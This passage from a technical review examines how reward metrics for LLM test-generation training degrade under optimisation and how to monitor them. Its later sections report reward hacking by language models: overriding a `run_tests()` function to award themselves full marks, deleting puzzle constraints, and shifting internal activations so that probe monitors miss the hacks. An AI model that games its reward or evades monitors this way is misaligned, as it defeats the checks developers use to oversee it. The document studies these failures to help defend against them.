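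Similar mistakes can also distort the score. If 60 of 100 contestants forget the same special case, one test of that case rejects 60% of the pool. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) argues that existing evaluations have inflated scores. It puts the results in a table with one row for each wrong program and one column for each test. The table's rank roughly counts the failure patterns that are not combinations of others, and the paper uses it to choose a small, varied set of wrong programs. Liang and colleagues took their wrong programs from this benchmark. Their effective kill of about 14% is not comparable with Ockhamareto's 44.6% because their generator never sees a correct program. The choice of wrong programs may also account for some of the gap.

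The third problem is that Ockhamareto's evaluation checks each test against a reference solution but no other correct programs. The source-comparison test from the first section would score perfectly, although it would reject nearly all other correct submissions. *CodeContests+* (2025) evaluates tests on 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, and reports the share of correct ones accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. CodeContests includes labelled correct submissions, so a similar check would have been easy to add. Nothing in the results suggests that the model learned to compare source code, since its score of 44.6% is far below perfect.

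Huang and colleagues also did not measure Best-of-N selection, which invalid tests can mislead, or any other downstream score. Their experiments therefore don't show whether giving up 8.3 points of accuracy for 8.7 points of mutation score produces suites that choose better programs.

### How small suites became

On ULT, the trained model wrote 3.02 tests per function on average. The median and 90th percentile were both 3, and the longest suite had 6. The reward was meant to encourage suites of a suitable size, but the model seems to have settled on three tests for nearly every function.

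Another experiment in the same paper suggests that functions differ much more than that. Huang and colleagues drew 50 suites per model for each of 100 functions and looked for the point beyond which further tests added little to the mutation score. The median was 3 tests, but functions ranged from 1 to 14, and neither a function's length nor its number of branches predicted this number. Three tests is therefore reasonable on average, but too few for functions that need ten or more and too many for those that need only one or two.

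Mutation score per test, which the paper reports as "efficiency", is a poor monitor because it rises whenever suites shrink faster than fault detection does. It kept rising in both weight experiments, even where mutation score fell. For example, raising the credit weight from 0.5 to 0.75 increased efficiency from 19.2% to 19.8% while the model caught fewer faults.

### MIST-RL on another base model

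*MIST-RL* reports a mutation score of 74.0% on HumanEval+, and the re-implementation reached a misleadingly similar 74.5%. Untrained Qwen3.5-4B already scored 69.1%, so the re-implementation gained 5.4 points, compared with 28.5 in the original. On MBPP+ it gained 5.5 points, compared with 9.2. Huang and colleagues also built their own pools of mutants with Cosmic Ray, so the two HumanEval+ scores are based on different sets of faults.

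The re-implementation seems to have lost one of the original's main features, its small test suites. With its redundancy penalty, the original wrote 6.1 tests per suite on HumanEval+, while the new version wrote a median of 13 on TestGenEval-Lite. A difference in procedure probably explains this. Huang and colleagues describe their version as learning to write one test at a time, but they evaluated every model by asking for a whole suite in one response. A model that learned to add one useful test has had little practice in deciding when to stop, and only its first five tests count toward the score.

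MIST-RL's rules may explain its high accuracy. In the original version, a test that fails on correct code earns a penalty and ends the suite, so the model loses any reward from later tests. Under Ockhamareto, a wrong test slightly reduces the accuracy term and loses some credit, but the remaining tests still count. If the new version of MIST-RL kept the original rule, the accuracy gap between the two systems is largely due to how heavily each one penalizes mistakes.

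### One harness and the best checkpoints

The same program scores suites in training and in evaluation, and for four of the five benchmarks it also runs mutants from the same tool. Huang and colleagues did this for consistency, but it means any flaw in the scoring affects the reward and the reported result equally. Suppose the program counted a test that sometimes fails at random as having caught a mutant. Training would make such tests more common, and the mutation score would rise on every benchmark, including on functions the model had never seen. CodeContests uses different faults but the same program to run the tests, so it would not expose this problem. An independent scorer would help, even if it were slower and ran only on a sample of the suites.

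The training set comes from a collection that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*. The collection contains every ULT function and about 14,000 others whose tests may already exist in public code, so keeping the training and evaluation functions separate depends on careful filtering. The Ockhamareto paper reports removing all evaluation tasks from the training set. Without that step, the results on ULT would partly measure memorization.

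The second limit is that, for each credit weight, the researchers' table shows only the version of the model, or checkpoint, with the highest mutation score on the first five tests. The maximum of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, and the table would not show whether the score collapsed after its peak. Comparing the rows is still reasonable, since the same rule applied to each, but the table may overstate the gain over the untrained model if the researchers chose checkpoints using the evaluation functions themselves, which the paper does not make clear.

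Selecting the checkpoint with the most kills also affects the accuracy column, because where accuracy and kills conflict, that checkpoint is likely to have relatively low accuracy. The steady decline from 77.1% to 62.5% therefore reflects both the weight and the selection rule. Reporting every run at the same step, as Liang and colleagues did for their three rewards, would separate the two effects.

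## Which metrics degrade fastest

Comparing runs at equal training steps would also help rank the metrics. The ideal experiment would start several copies of one model, reward each copy for a different test metric, and track the other metrics for every copy. No published study seems to do this with assertion accuracy, coverage, mutation score and bug-detection rate. A September 2026 study of coding agents comes closest, because it trains one model with several rewards from the same starting point.

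### Several rewards from one checkpoint

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, train a 30-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software projects. For each bug, the model writes a patch and a test of that patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests decide whether the patch is correct. A separate program then makes altered versions of the patch, some by fixed rules and some with a frozen language model. It keeps the versions that the hidden tests reject, and adds the model's other failed patches for the same bug. The reward is

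reward = 3.0 × (patch is correct) + 1.0 × verification + two smaller terms

The verification score is the share of wrong patches that the generated test rejects, plus 0.5 if it rejects them all. The model loses 0.5 if the test accepts the model's own wrong patch and 0.25 if it rejects the model's own correct one. This is close to a mutation score, except that the mutants are variants of the patch the model has just written.

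The runs in the next table started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and had the same number of updates. Precision is the share of correct patches among those that the generated test accepts. The last column is the share of other correct patches that the test accepts. All figures are percentages measured on 270 bugs held out from training.

| Reward | Bugs fixed at first attempt | Precision of the tests | Correct alternatives accepted |
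|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting checkpoint) | 35.2 | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| correct patch only | 39.6 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| correct patch and verification | 40.7 | 38.4 | 72.0 |
| the same, with extra credit for assertions that catch something | 43.0 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| control based on earlier mutation rewards | 40.7 | 35.5 | 60.0 |

Adding verification to the reward made the tests better at rejecting wrong patches and at accepting correct ones. The control in the last row improved only at rejecting wrong patches: its precision rose by 8.7 points, but it accepted no more correct alternatives than the starting checkpoint. It has higher precision than the run that rewarded only correct patches, but it accepts fewer correct alternatives. A score based on rejections can fail to detect that tests reject correct patches, as the source-comparison test in the first section would.

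Two sweeps varied the strength of optimization. With 4, 6 and 16 attempts per bug in each GRPO group, precision was 39.0%, 41.7% and 42.6%, and the share of bugs fixed was 41.5%, 43.0% and 43.3%. Both rose with diminishing returns. Lowering the weight on correct patches raised precision from 41.7% to 43.2% but cut the share of bugs fixed from 43.0% to 38.9%. This divergence is weak evidence about the test metric, because a model rewarded less for correct patches will probably write fewer of them however good its tests are.

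The evaluation also ran the generated tests on wrong patches from four sources. The tests rejected 91.0% of mutants made with the rules used in training, 84.0% of mutants made with other rules, 79.0% of variants from a language model not used in training, and 74.0% of real failed repairs by other systems. This 17-point drop is not a sign of Goodhart's law, because the starting checkpoint's tests showed nearly the same drop. The trained model's tests had rejection rates 11 to 12 points higher than the starting checkpoint's on all four sources. The rejection rate on mutants made with the training rules therefore overestimates how many real mistakes the tests would catch, but its rise during training overestimates their improvement only slightly.

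*ATGen* reports a smaller sweep, which increased the group size from six to eight. Without an adversary, the increase raised the input attack rate from 47.6% to 49.1% and lowered output accuracy from 73.8% to 69.6%. With the adversary, the attack rate fell from 49.2% to 47.9% and accuracy barely changed (75.0% to 75.3%). Because the effects were opposite in the two versions of the system, the sweep gives little evidence about which metric degrades first.

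### The cases side by side

The next table sets these results beside the earlier ones. Gains are in percentage points unless the entry gives another unit.

| Rewarded metric | Its gain | Score reported beside it | That score's gain | Form of degradation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style properties (RLSQM) | tests that call the method: +17.9 | tests with an assertion | +23.1 | cannot tell | weak: no measure of faults |
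| Coverage (TestDecision) | branch coverage up by at least 38% of its starting value | bugs found | up 58% to 95% | none visible | weak: far more tests ran at all |
| Accuracy alone (CURE variant) | not given as a number | wrong programs that pass a valid test | 42.2%, against 36.5% with CURE's reward | decoupling | moderate: one run each, no figure from before training |
| Accuracy alone (UTRL variant, 50 steps) | reached 64.3% | Best-of-32 accuracy | +3.3 | none visible | weak: short run |
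| Accuracy as part of CURE's reward | +37.8 | Best-of-16 accuracy | +9.0 | possible decoupling | weak: the coder improved too |
| Input attack rate and accuracy (ATGen) | attack rate +15.0 over rewarding joint success | joint rate | +0.3 | decoupling | moderate: one run each |
| 0.2 × accuracy + 0.8 × mutation score (plain GRPO, TestGenEval-Lite) | +3.6 | mutation score by itself | −3.0 | reversal | weak: could be chance |
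| Mutation score (MIST-RL) | +28.5 | problems solved by reranking | +5 of 164 | partial decoupling | weak: could be chance |
| Mutation score (TestSmith) | +25.0, to 100% | Pass@5 | +17.7 | saturation | strong for the ceiling, silent on usefulness |
| Mutation score, accuracy and suite size (Ockhamareto) | mutation score +35.4 | wrong human submissions rejected | +33.0 | none visible | moderate: many more tests were valid |
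| Rejection of wrong patches (repair agents) | familiar mutants: +11 to 12 | genuine failed repairs rejected | +12 | none visible | moderate: one system |
| Bug-detection rate (UTRL) | −0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Best-of-32 accuracy | +5.1 | scale drift | strong: the candidates stayed the same |

The evidence is strongest for saturation and scale drift, which are also the easiest forms of degradation to prove. A score of 100% cannot rise further, and a score that drops when the opponent changes no longer means the same thing. Detecting decoupling requires a trustworthy second score, which most of these studies lack or measure too imprecisely, so the table may understate how common decoupling is.

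### Three properties of a metric

How the metrics work still gives grounds for ranking them by how fast they degrade. The most important property is how easily a generator can raise the metric without catching more faults. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compression that gives very different behaviours the same score, so training drifts towards the easiest of them.

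Suppose the shipping function's only test checks that a 4 kg standard parcel costs 5. The test executes four of the function's six lines and rejects one of the ten mutants. Adding a call for a 12 kg express parcel without checking the result raises coverage from 67% to 100%, but the mutation score stays at 0.10. Unchecked calls also inflate assertion accuracy. If one of two tests is wrong, adding eight unchecked calls raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9.

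A model can also raise its mutation score without writing better tests, but an evaluator can block some of these shortcuts. For example, a test that calls a function without checking the result still rejects any mutant that crashes. Mohsin and colleagues count a rejection only when an assertion fails. When they allowed crashes to count, precision dropped from 41.7% to 33.0%, and the model fixed 39.6% of the bugs instead of 43.0%.

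Metrics also degrade faster when tests can reach the maximum score sooner. Tests that check almost nothing can score 100% on assertion accuracy for any function, and a few well-chosen calls can reach 100% coverage. Mutation score rises more slowly as a suite grows. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's first three tests achieved 99% of the mutation score of its first five. How soon tests reach the ceiling also depends on the pool of bugs or wrong patches used to score them. TestSmith's model exhausted its pool of synthetic bugs, whereas the repair agents' tests rejected every wrong patch for only 15.6% of the bugs after training, up from 2.8%.

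Finally, a metric is hard to monitor if the standard it is measured against changes during training. Assertion accuracy uses the same reference solution throughout, and coverage uses the same code. Mutation score is equally stable if the mutants stay the same, as they do in Ockhamareto, which builds the pool for each function once. In the repair study, the wrong patches change with the model's own patches, so Mohsin and colleagues compared the tests on a frozen collection of repairs. On that collection, rejection of wrong repairs rose from 73.0% to 87.4%, and acceptance of correct ones from 72.0% to 80.0%. Bug-detection rate has the least stable standard, because the opponent trains against the tests.

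### A tentative order

Given these properties, assertion accuracy rewarded alone should degrade fastest, with coverage close behind. A generator can raise either without checking anything, but to raise coverage it must run more of the program. Mutation score on a fixed pool of mutants should hold up longer and then saturate. Bug-detection rate against a live opponent should saturate last, since an improving coder keeps making mistakes that are harder to detect, and this makes it the best training signal of the four within a round. But its values stop being comparable as soon as the coder changes, so it is the worst of the four for measuring progress across rounds.

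The accuracy-only runs in CURE and Code-A1 are consistent with ranking accuracy as the fastest metric to degrade. Plain GRPO on TestGenEval-Lite is too, because accuracy rose steeply within a single run while mutation score did not. The UTRL variant is an exception, because its tests selected programs almost as well as tests from the model trained on the mixed reward.

The exception probably arises because the model started out weak, and a weak model's early gains in accuracy are useful. The ranking should therefore measure how fast metrics degrade after those gains, though the gains may take a long time.

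There is much less evidence for coverage's place in this ranking. The argument for it relies on coverage's weak correlation with fault detection among suites of equal size and on the ease of adding calls whose results no test checks. TestDecision, the only case in the table that trained on coverage for unit tests, neither supports nor refutes the argument, because far more of its tests ran after training than before. Ockhamareto did not include coverage in its reward, so its results don't show what happens to coverage when a model is trained on it.

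The evidence is strongest for mutation score's place in the ranking. The Ockhamareto model improved when tested on wrong programs written by people, and the repair agents' gain was almost as large on genuine failed repairs. MIST-RL is evidence against this placement because its gain in reranking was small, but invalid tests could explain that as well as a degraded metric could. TestSmith confirms that mutation score saturates, and the repair study suggests that new and varied wrong programs delay this. When the reward used only rule-made mutants, precision was 35.0% instead of 41.7%.

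Rewarding ATGen's input attack rate barely increased the number of usable tests, so this order depends on checking that tests are valid. Without that check, a fault-based metric can be as easy to inflate as assertion accuracy.

### Why the order is weak

The cases differ in much more than the metric. Plain GRPO and Ockhamareto used the same base model and the same suite reward, but mutation score on ULT rose by 4.4 points with plain GRPO and 35.4 points with Ockhamareto. Since two ways of rewarding largely the same metric differed by 31 points, a difference between metrics in separate papers could easily come from the training method.

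The accuracy-only runs are also all ablations, meant to show that the main reward is better, so researchers may have tuned them less carefully. Most of the mutation-score results come from systems the researchers were trying to make work. Some of the gap between the two metrics could therefore come from a difference in tuning effort.

Dividing the downstream gain by the gain in the metric is an unreliable way to compare metrics, because the result depends on which gains are counted. In CURE, Best-of-N accuracy rose by 9.0 points while test accuracy rose by 37.8, a ratio of 0.24. In MIST-RL, reranking with ten candidates gained 3.0 points while mutation score rose by 28.5, a ratio of 0.11. By this measure, a point of test accuracy seems to bring about twice the gain of a point of mutation score. But 5.3 of CURE's 9.0 points match the coder's own improvement, and subtracting them lowers its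 ratio to 0.10, about the same as MIST-RL's. Neither calculation allows for the different ceilings, or for the possibility that MIST-RL's five extra problems were luck.

Comparing how fast metrics degrade also requires a measure of time, and training steps are a poor one. In Xu and colleagues' system, TCS, the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 200 steps to reach about 75% accuracy, while the 7-billion-parameter model took 40. How much each step changes the model also varies between systems, depending on the learning rate, the batch and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. That penalty has a weight of 0.1 in Ockhamareto and 0.01 in Wang and colleagues' CURE, while MIST-RL and the repair study have none.

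KL distance from the starting policy would be a better measure of training progress for these runs, since they all use similar reinforcement-learning methods. With a fixed pool of candidate programs, one could train on each metric in turn and record the KL distance at which Best-of-N accuracy peaks. The metric whose accuracy peak comes at the smallest distance would degrade fastest. The result might still depend on the base model, because a model that already writes valid tests would stop benefiting from an accuracy reward almost immediately.

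## Whether a separate metric must be kept for monitoring

Best-of-N accuracy can show where training starts to do harm only if it is kept out of the reward. Many published systems are instead monitored with a metric that is also rewarded. Lee and colleagues used the rewarded score on unseen tasks to decide when to stop training, and Huang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest mutation score, which was also the largest part of their reward. A developer could defend at least five policies for monitoring a test generator, but no published study seems to have compared them.

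### What each policy can miss

The simplest policy is to compute only the rewarded metric, on held-out problems. This needs no new code and exposes memorisation, but it does not expose a weakness that training and evaluation share. If the same operators made both sets of mutants, a generator that catches only the faults those operators produce will score as well on new functions as on old ones. Adding more unseen functions would not reveal a habit of writing one-test suites like the one with the 11 kg express parcel.

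Taking the evaluation faults from a different source closes that gap, and the repair study by Mohsin and colleagues confirmed in this way that the gains carried over to real mistakes. It does not help against an exploit that works on any fault, such as the source-comparison test. Slow tests would be another such exploit if the scoring program counted every timeout as a rejection, because they would get credit for catching faults of all kinds.

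A metric outside the reward can catch these cases. The share of other correct programs that a suite accepts is a good candidate, because the source-comparison test scores close to zero on it. But such a metric detects only the failure it measures. MIST-RL's suites more than doubled in length without the redundancy penalty, and neither mutation score nor the acceptance of correct programs would have shown it. A developer therefore has to guess in advance what might go wrong or keep several metrics.

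A downstream score such as best-of-N accuracy on a frozen pool of programs measures the job the tests have to do, so some developers will say it is the only metric that counts. It is hard to inflate with type checks or source comparisons, because both give right and wrong candidates the same score. But it reacts slowly. Replacing Code-A1's untrained tester with the trained one raised it by less than a point, although the tests had clearly improved. Small changes also take many problems to detect. At 15% accuracy, roughly the level in the UTRL experiments, a one-point gain reaches two standard errors only with about 10,000 problems if each checkpoint gets its own sample. If two checkpoints share a set and get the same result on 97% of the problems, about 1,200 are enough, but Lee and colleagues had 945. A flat curve also doesn't show the cause, because weak tests and a pool without correct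 candidates look the same.

The opposite policy is to put every useful metric into the reward, on the grounds that a model cannot learn from a metric that its developers hold back. For example, the invented generator with an accuracy reward ended up writing only type checks. Adding a mutation reward fixes this, as the first three rows of the table show.

| Kind of test | True value | Accuracy reward | Mutation reward | Sum |
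|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact-value check | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| type check | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| broken test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| source comparison | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the model ever discovers the source comparison in the last row, training will favour it over all the others, and the developer will have no metric kept out of the reward with which to detect this.

A metric can also fall while it is part of the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model to write biographies, rewarding the number of facts, the share that were true, and the quality of the writing. The detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The published totals imply that detail counted twice in the reward. Plain GRPO on Huang and colleagues' suite reward showed a similar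 pattern, with accuracy rising and fault detection falling on two benchmarks. In both cases, logging each component separately is enough to see the problem, so a developer should do at least that under this policy.

### How a held-out metric leaks into training

A metric that is never part of the reward can still shape the model, because developers use it to make decisions. They keep the checkpoint that scores highest on it, choose the reward weights that raise it, and stop training when it levels off. Each decision favours models that score well on the metric, whether or not their tests are better.

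Suppose a run leaves ten checkpoints that are all equally good, with a true Best-of-N accuracy of 60%, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The developer keeps the top checkpoint and reports about 61.5%, although no checkpoint is better than 60%. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates:

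| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

One point of noise is realistic, since 945 problems at 15% accuracy give a standard error of about 1.2 points. Checkpoints are usually tested on the same problems, so part of the noise is common to all of them and does not affect which one scores highest. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, picking the best of ten checkpoints inflates the result by about 0.8 points. That is still as large as some differences that researchers interpret, such as the 0.7-point lead of UTRL's mixed reward over validity-only training with the 8B coder. The inflation also favors the trained model in comparisons, because developers typically measure the untrained model once and the trained model many times.

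Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh problems removes the inflation from noise, because the new noise is independent of the choice. It doesn't remove errors that the metric would repeat on any set of problems. Suppose the ten checkpoints differ in true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and the metric has a repeatable error of typically half a point on each. The winner then scores about 1.7 points above the average checkpoint and is really about 1.4 points better. Selection was worth doing, but the score overstates its benefit, and a new sample of problems would give the same 1.7.

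Trying several reward weights increases the number of candidate models. A developer who tries four weights and saves ten checkpoints for each is choosing among 40 models. Because the developer uses the held-out metric to choose both the weight and the checkpoint, its final value is weak evidence that either choice was right.

Using a metric to select models puts far less pressure on it than using it as a training reward. Choosing one model out of 40 passes at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information from the metric to the model. A GRPO run of 200 steps with 256 responses per step trains on 51,200 graded responses. A metric that developers use only for selection should therefore lose its value slowly, mostly because the selected model's score overstates its quality. The danger grows when developers start the next project from the selected model and use the same metric to select again.

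A signal can also become part of the reward by accident. OpenAI reported that automated graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, while some recent models were being trained. Redwood Research reviewed the report in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

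### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a sealed metric, which the developer computes once, after making every choice. For instance, the developer could select the checkpoint by best-of-N accuracy and use the acceptance of other correct programs as the sealed metric. Building a second metric takes work, and its result is hard to use. If the developer retrains because of a bad sealed score, the metric has become a selection metric, and the next run needs a new one. Splitting the problems in two and keeping one half sealed takes less work, but it removes only the sampling noise.

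A developer can also reduce the inflation by evaluating less often. In the example, running three evaluations instead of ten cuts it from 1.54 to 0.85 points. However, this delays detection, because a model can learn an exploit between two evaluations. One compromise is to continuously compute a metric that takes little compute, act on it only if it falls below a threshold set in advance, and save a more compute-intensive metric for a few planned evaluations. A threshold gives the developer much less room to select among checkpoints than a full ranking does.

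Freezing the pool of programs that the tests judge keeps scores comparable across a run and prevents the scale drift seen in the UTRL experiments. But a frozen pool becomes less useful over time, because improving tests come to catch nearly every mistake in it and it contains none of a newer coder's mistakes. Pools saved from the start, middle and end of the coder's training would delay this, but every suite would have to run three times.

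Refreshing the mutants with new operators or a new language model produces faults on which the generator has not trained, so a specialised generator loses points. But the new pool has its own equivalent mutants and its own difficulty, so a change in the score can come from the pool. The developer therefore has to score an older checkpoint on the new pool as well, which doubles the computation for a step that already took much of Huang and colleagues' training time. Another risk arises if the system that makes the new faults keeps adapting to the generator. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Keeping one fixed pool for the trend and a fresh pool for the final measurement avoids most of these problems.

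### Penalising with a monitor or filtering with it

Besides putting a metric in the reward or only monitoring it, developers can use it to choose which samples the model learns from, without changing the samples' rewards. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared these uses in an earlier post, *Steering RL Training* (2025). They trained a model to write solutions to programming problems, not tests, so the results apply to test metrics only by analogy.

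Qwen3-4B solved 992 medium and hard problems from the LeetCode collection. The model was told in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its answer. If the answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one, and the model could give itself full marks. Before training, the model did or tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

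The post compares four monitors:

- a ground-truth check, which knows whether the answer passes the real tests;
- the same check with some verdicts flipped at random, so that it is right 90% or 70% of the time;
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations;
- a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer.

Each monitor was used either to penalize flagged answers by as much as the reward for a correct answer, or to screen them out before the model is updated. An invented group of four test suites shows the difference when the monitor flags the one with the highest reward. The entries are advantages before scaling.

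| Reward | No monitor | Penalty of 0.9 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (flagged) | +0.300 | −0.375 | left out |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.225 | +0.100 |
| 0.5 | −0.100 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.200 | +0.025 | −0.100 |

The penalty pushes the model away from test suites the monitor flags and towards ones it does not flag. Screening only withholds reinforcement from flagged suites. Under both methods, a bad suite that the monitor misses still earns its full reward.

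With the ground-truth check, both methods almost eliminated hacking (about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening), and the models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. With weaker monitors, the penalty suppressed hacking better than screening did, with hacking rising above 20% in one penalty run and four screening runs. At equal monitor accuracy, however, the models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. Checking a monitor in advance can be misleading. The researchers tried several prompts for the judge on held-out data and chose one that identified hacks with 67% accuracy there, but its accuracy during training was only about 50%. Choosing among prompts may have inflated the 67% a little. The judge was also less accurate on long answers, and in one run the answers grew much longer as hacking became widespread.

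The run that failed despite a penalty had a monitor that was right 90% of the time. A hack earned 0.5 for its format when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5. The model solved only about a fifth of the problems at the start, so on most problems hacking earned more than an honest attempt would have. The same would apply to a test generator with a second metric in its reward. If honest tests usually earn little, an exploit that the second metric misses one time in ten can still be worth learning.

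The 2025 experiments had only three runs per setting. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used ten, with twice as many steps, and simple penalties from a probe or a judge now failed in most runs. Monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn. A noisy metric may therefore be safer in a reward than a more accurate one with a consistent blind spot. The main probe was also trained on different kinds of data than in 2025. A probe trained on hacks from the same environment again suppressed the behaviour, but in runs whose hacks it had not been trained on, the model's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score.

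Screening prevented this shift entirely. It did not prevent hacking, since the model could still use answers that the probe had misjudged from the beginning. It also did not help with judges. Keeping a metric out of the reward thus removes a reason for the model to adapt to it, but does not fix the metric's original flaws.

The most direct evidence on held-out metrics comes from three runs that penalised answers flagged by one judge. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the answers to three judges that had not been used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. The confidence intervals are wide, and stronger judges might have lost less accuracy. But the result suggests that a held-out metric can degrade almost as much as the rewarded one if both work in the same way. If a test generator is rewarded for mutation score, a second mutation tool would therefore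 probably be a poor held-out metric. Best-of-N accuracy or the acceptance of correct programs would probably be better.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a monitor that had a known gap. The model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both a solution and the function that checks it. The monitor caught only answers that replaced the checking function with a trivial one. When the reward penalized those answers, the model stopped giving them, and the monitor no longer detected any cheating. But in about 26% of its attempts, the model deleted one of the puzzle's constraints from the checking function. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference.

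Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model, updates only one set on flagged attempts, and deletes that set after training. Cheating of every kind then fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors. A test generator could be trained the same way, with suites that reject correct programs as the flagged attempts, but nobody seems to have tried it.

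OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the same rule to a model's chain of thought. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, it recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

### When the exploit does not appear

A metric does not automatically degrade when used as a reward. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce reward hacking on purpose, again with models that write solutions rather than tests. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and one secure verifier checks every answer properly. The difference between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards serves as a held-out measure of hacking.

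In reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI tried many variations and got substantial hacking only when the prompt told the model to look for exploits. Part of the difference came from honest but buggy solutions that some flawed verifiers passed because they had too few tests. This kind of held-out measure therefore mixes exploits with ordinary weaknesses of the verifier, and someone has to read samples to tell them apart.

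How often a model uses exploits without being asked seems to depend on its family. EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

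Qwen3-4B, from the same family, exploited the `run_tests()` loophole in every run, probably because the loophole was identical in all 992 problems. A single lucky discovery earned reward on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's models had to find a different trick for each type of verifier. Test generators are closer to the `run_tests()` case, because a type check or an unchecked call works on almost any function. The comparison suggests watching most closely for exploits that work across functions.

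EleutherAI also proposes monitoring training with "canaries", easily hackable problems in the evaluation set, but reports no results for them. For a test generator, a canary could be a function like the shipping example, where the developer knows that the highest-scoring test suite is a poor one. If the generator starts writing that suite, it warns the developer without relying on an average score.
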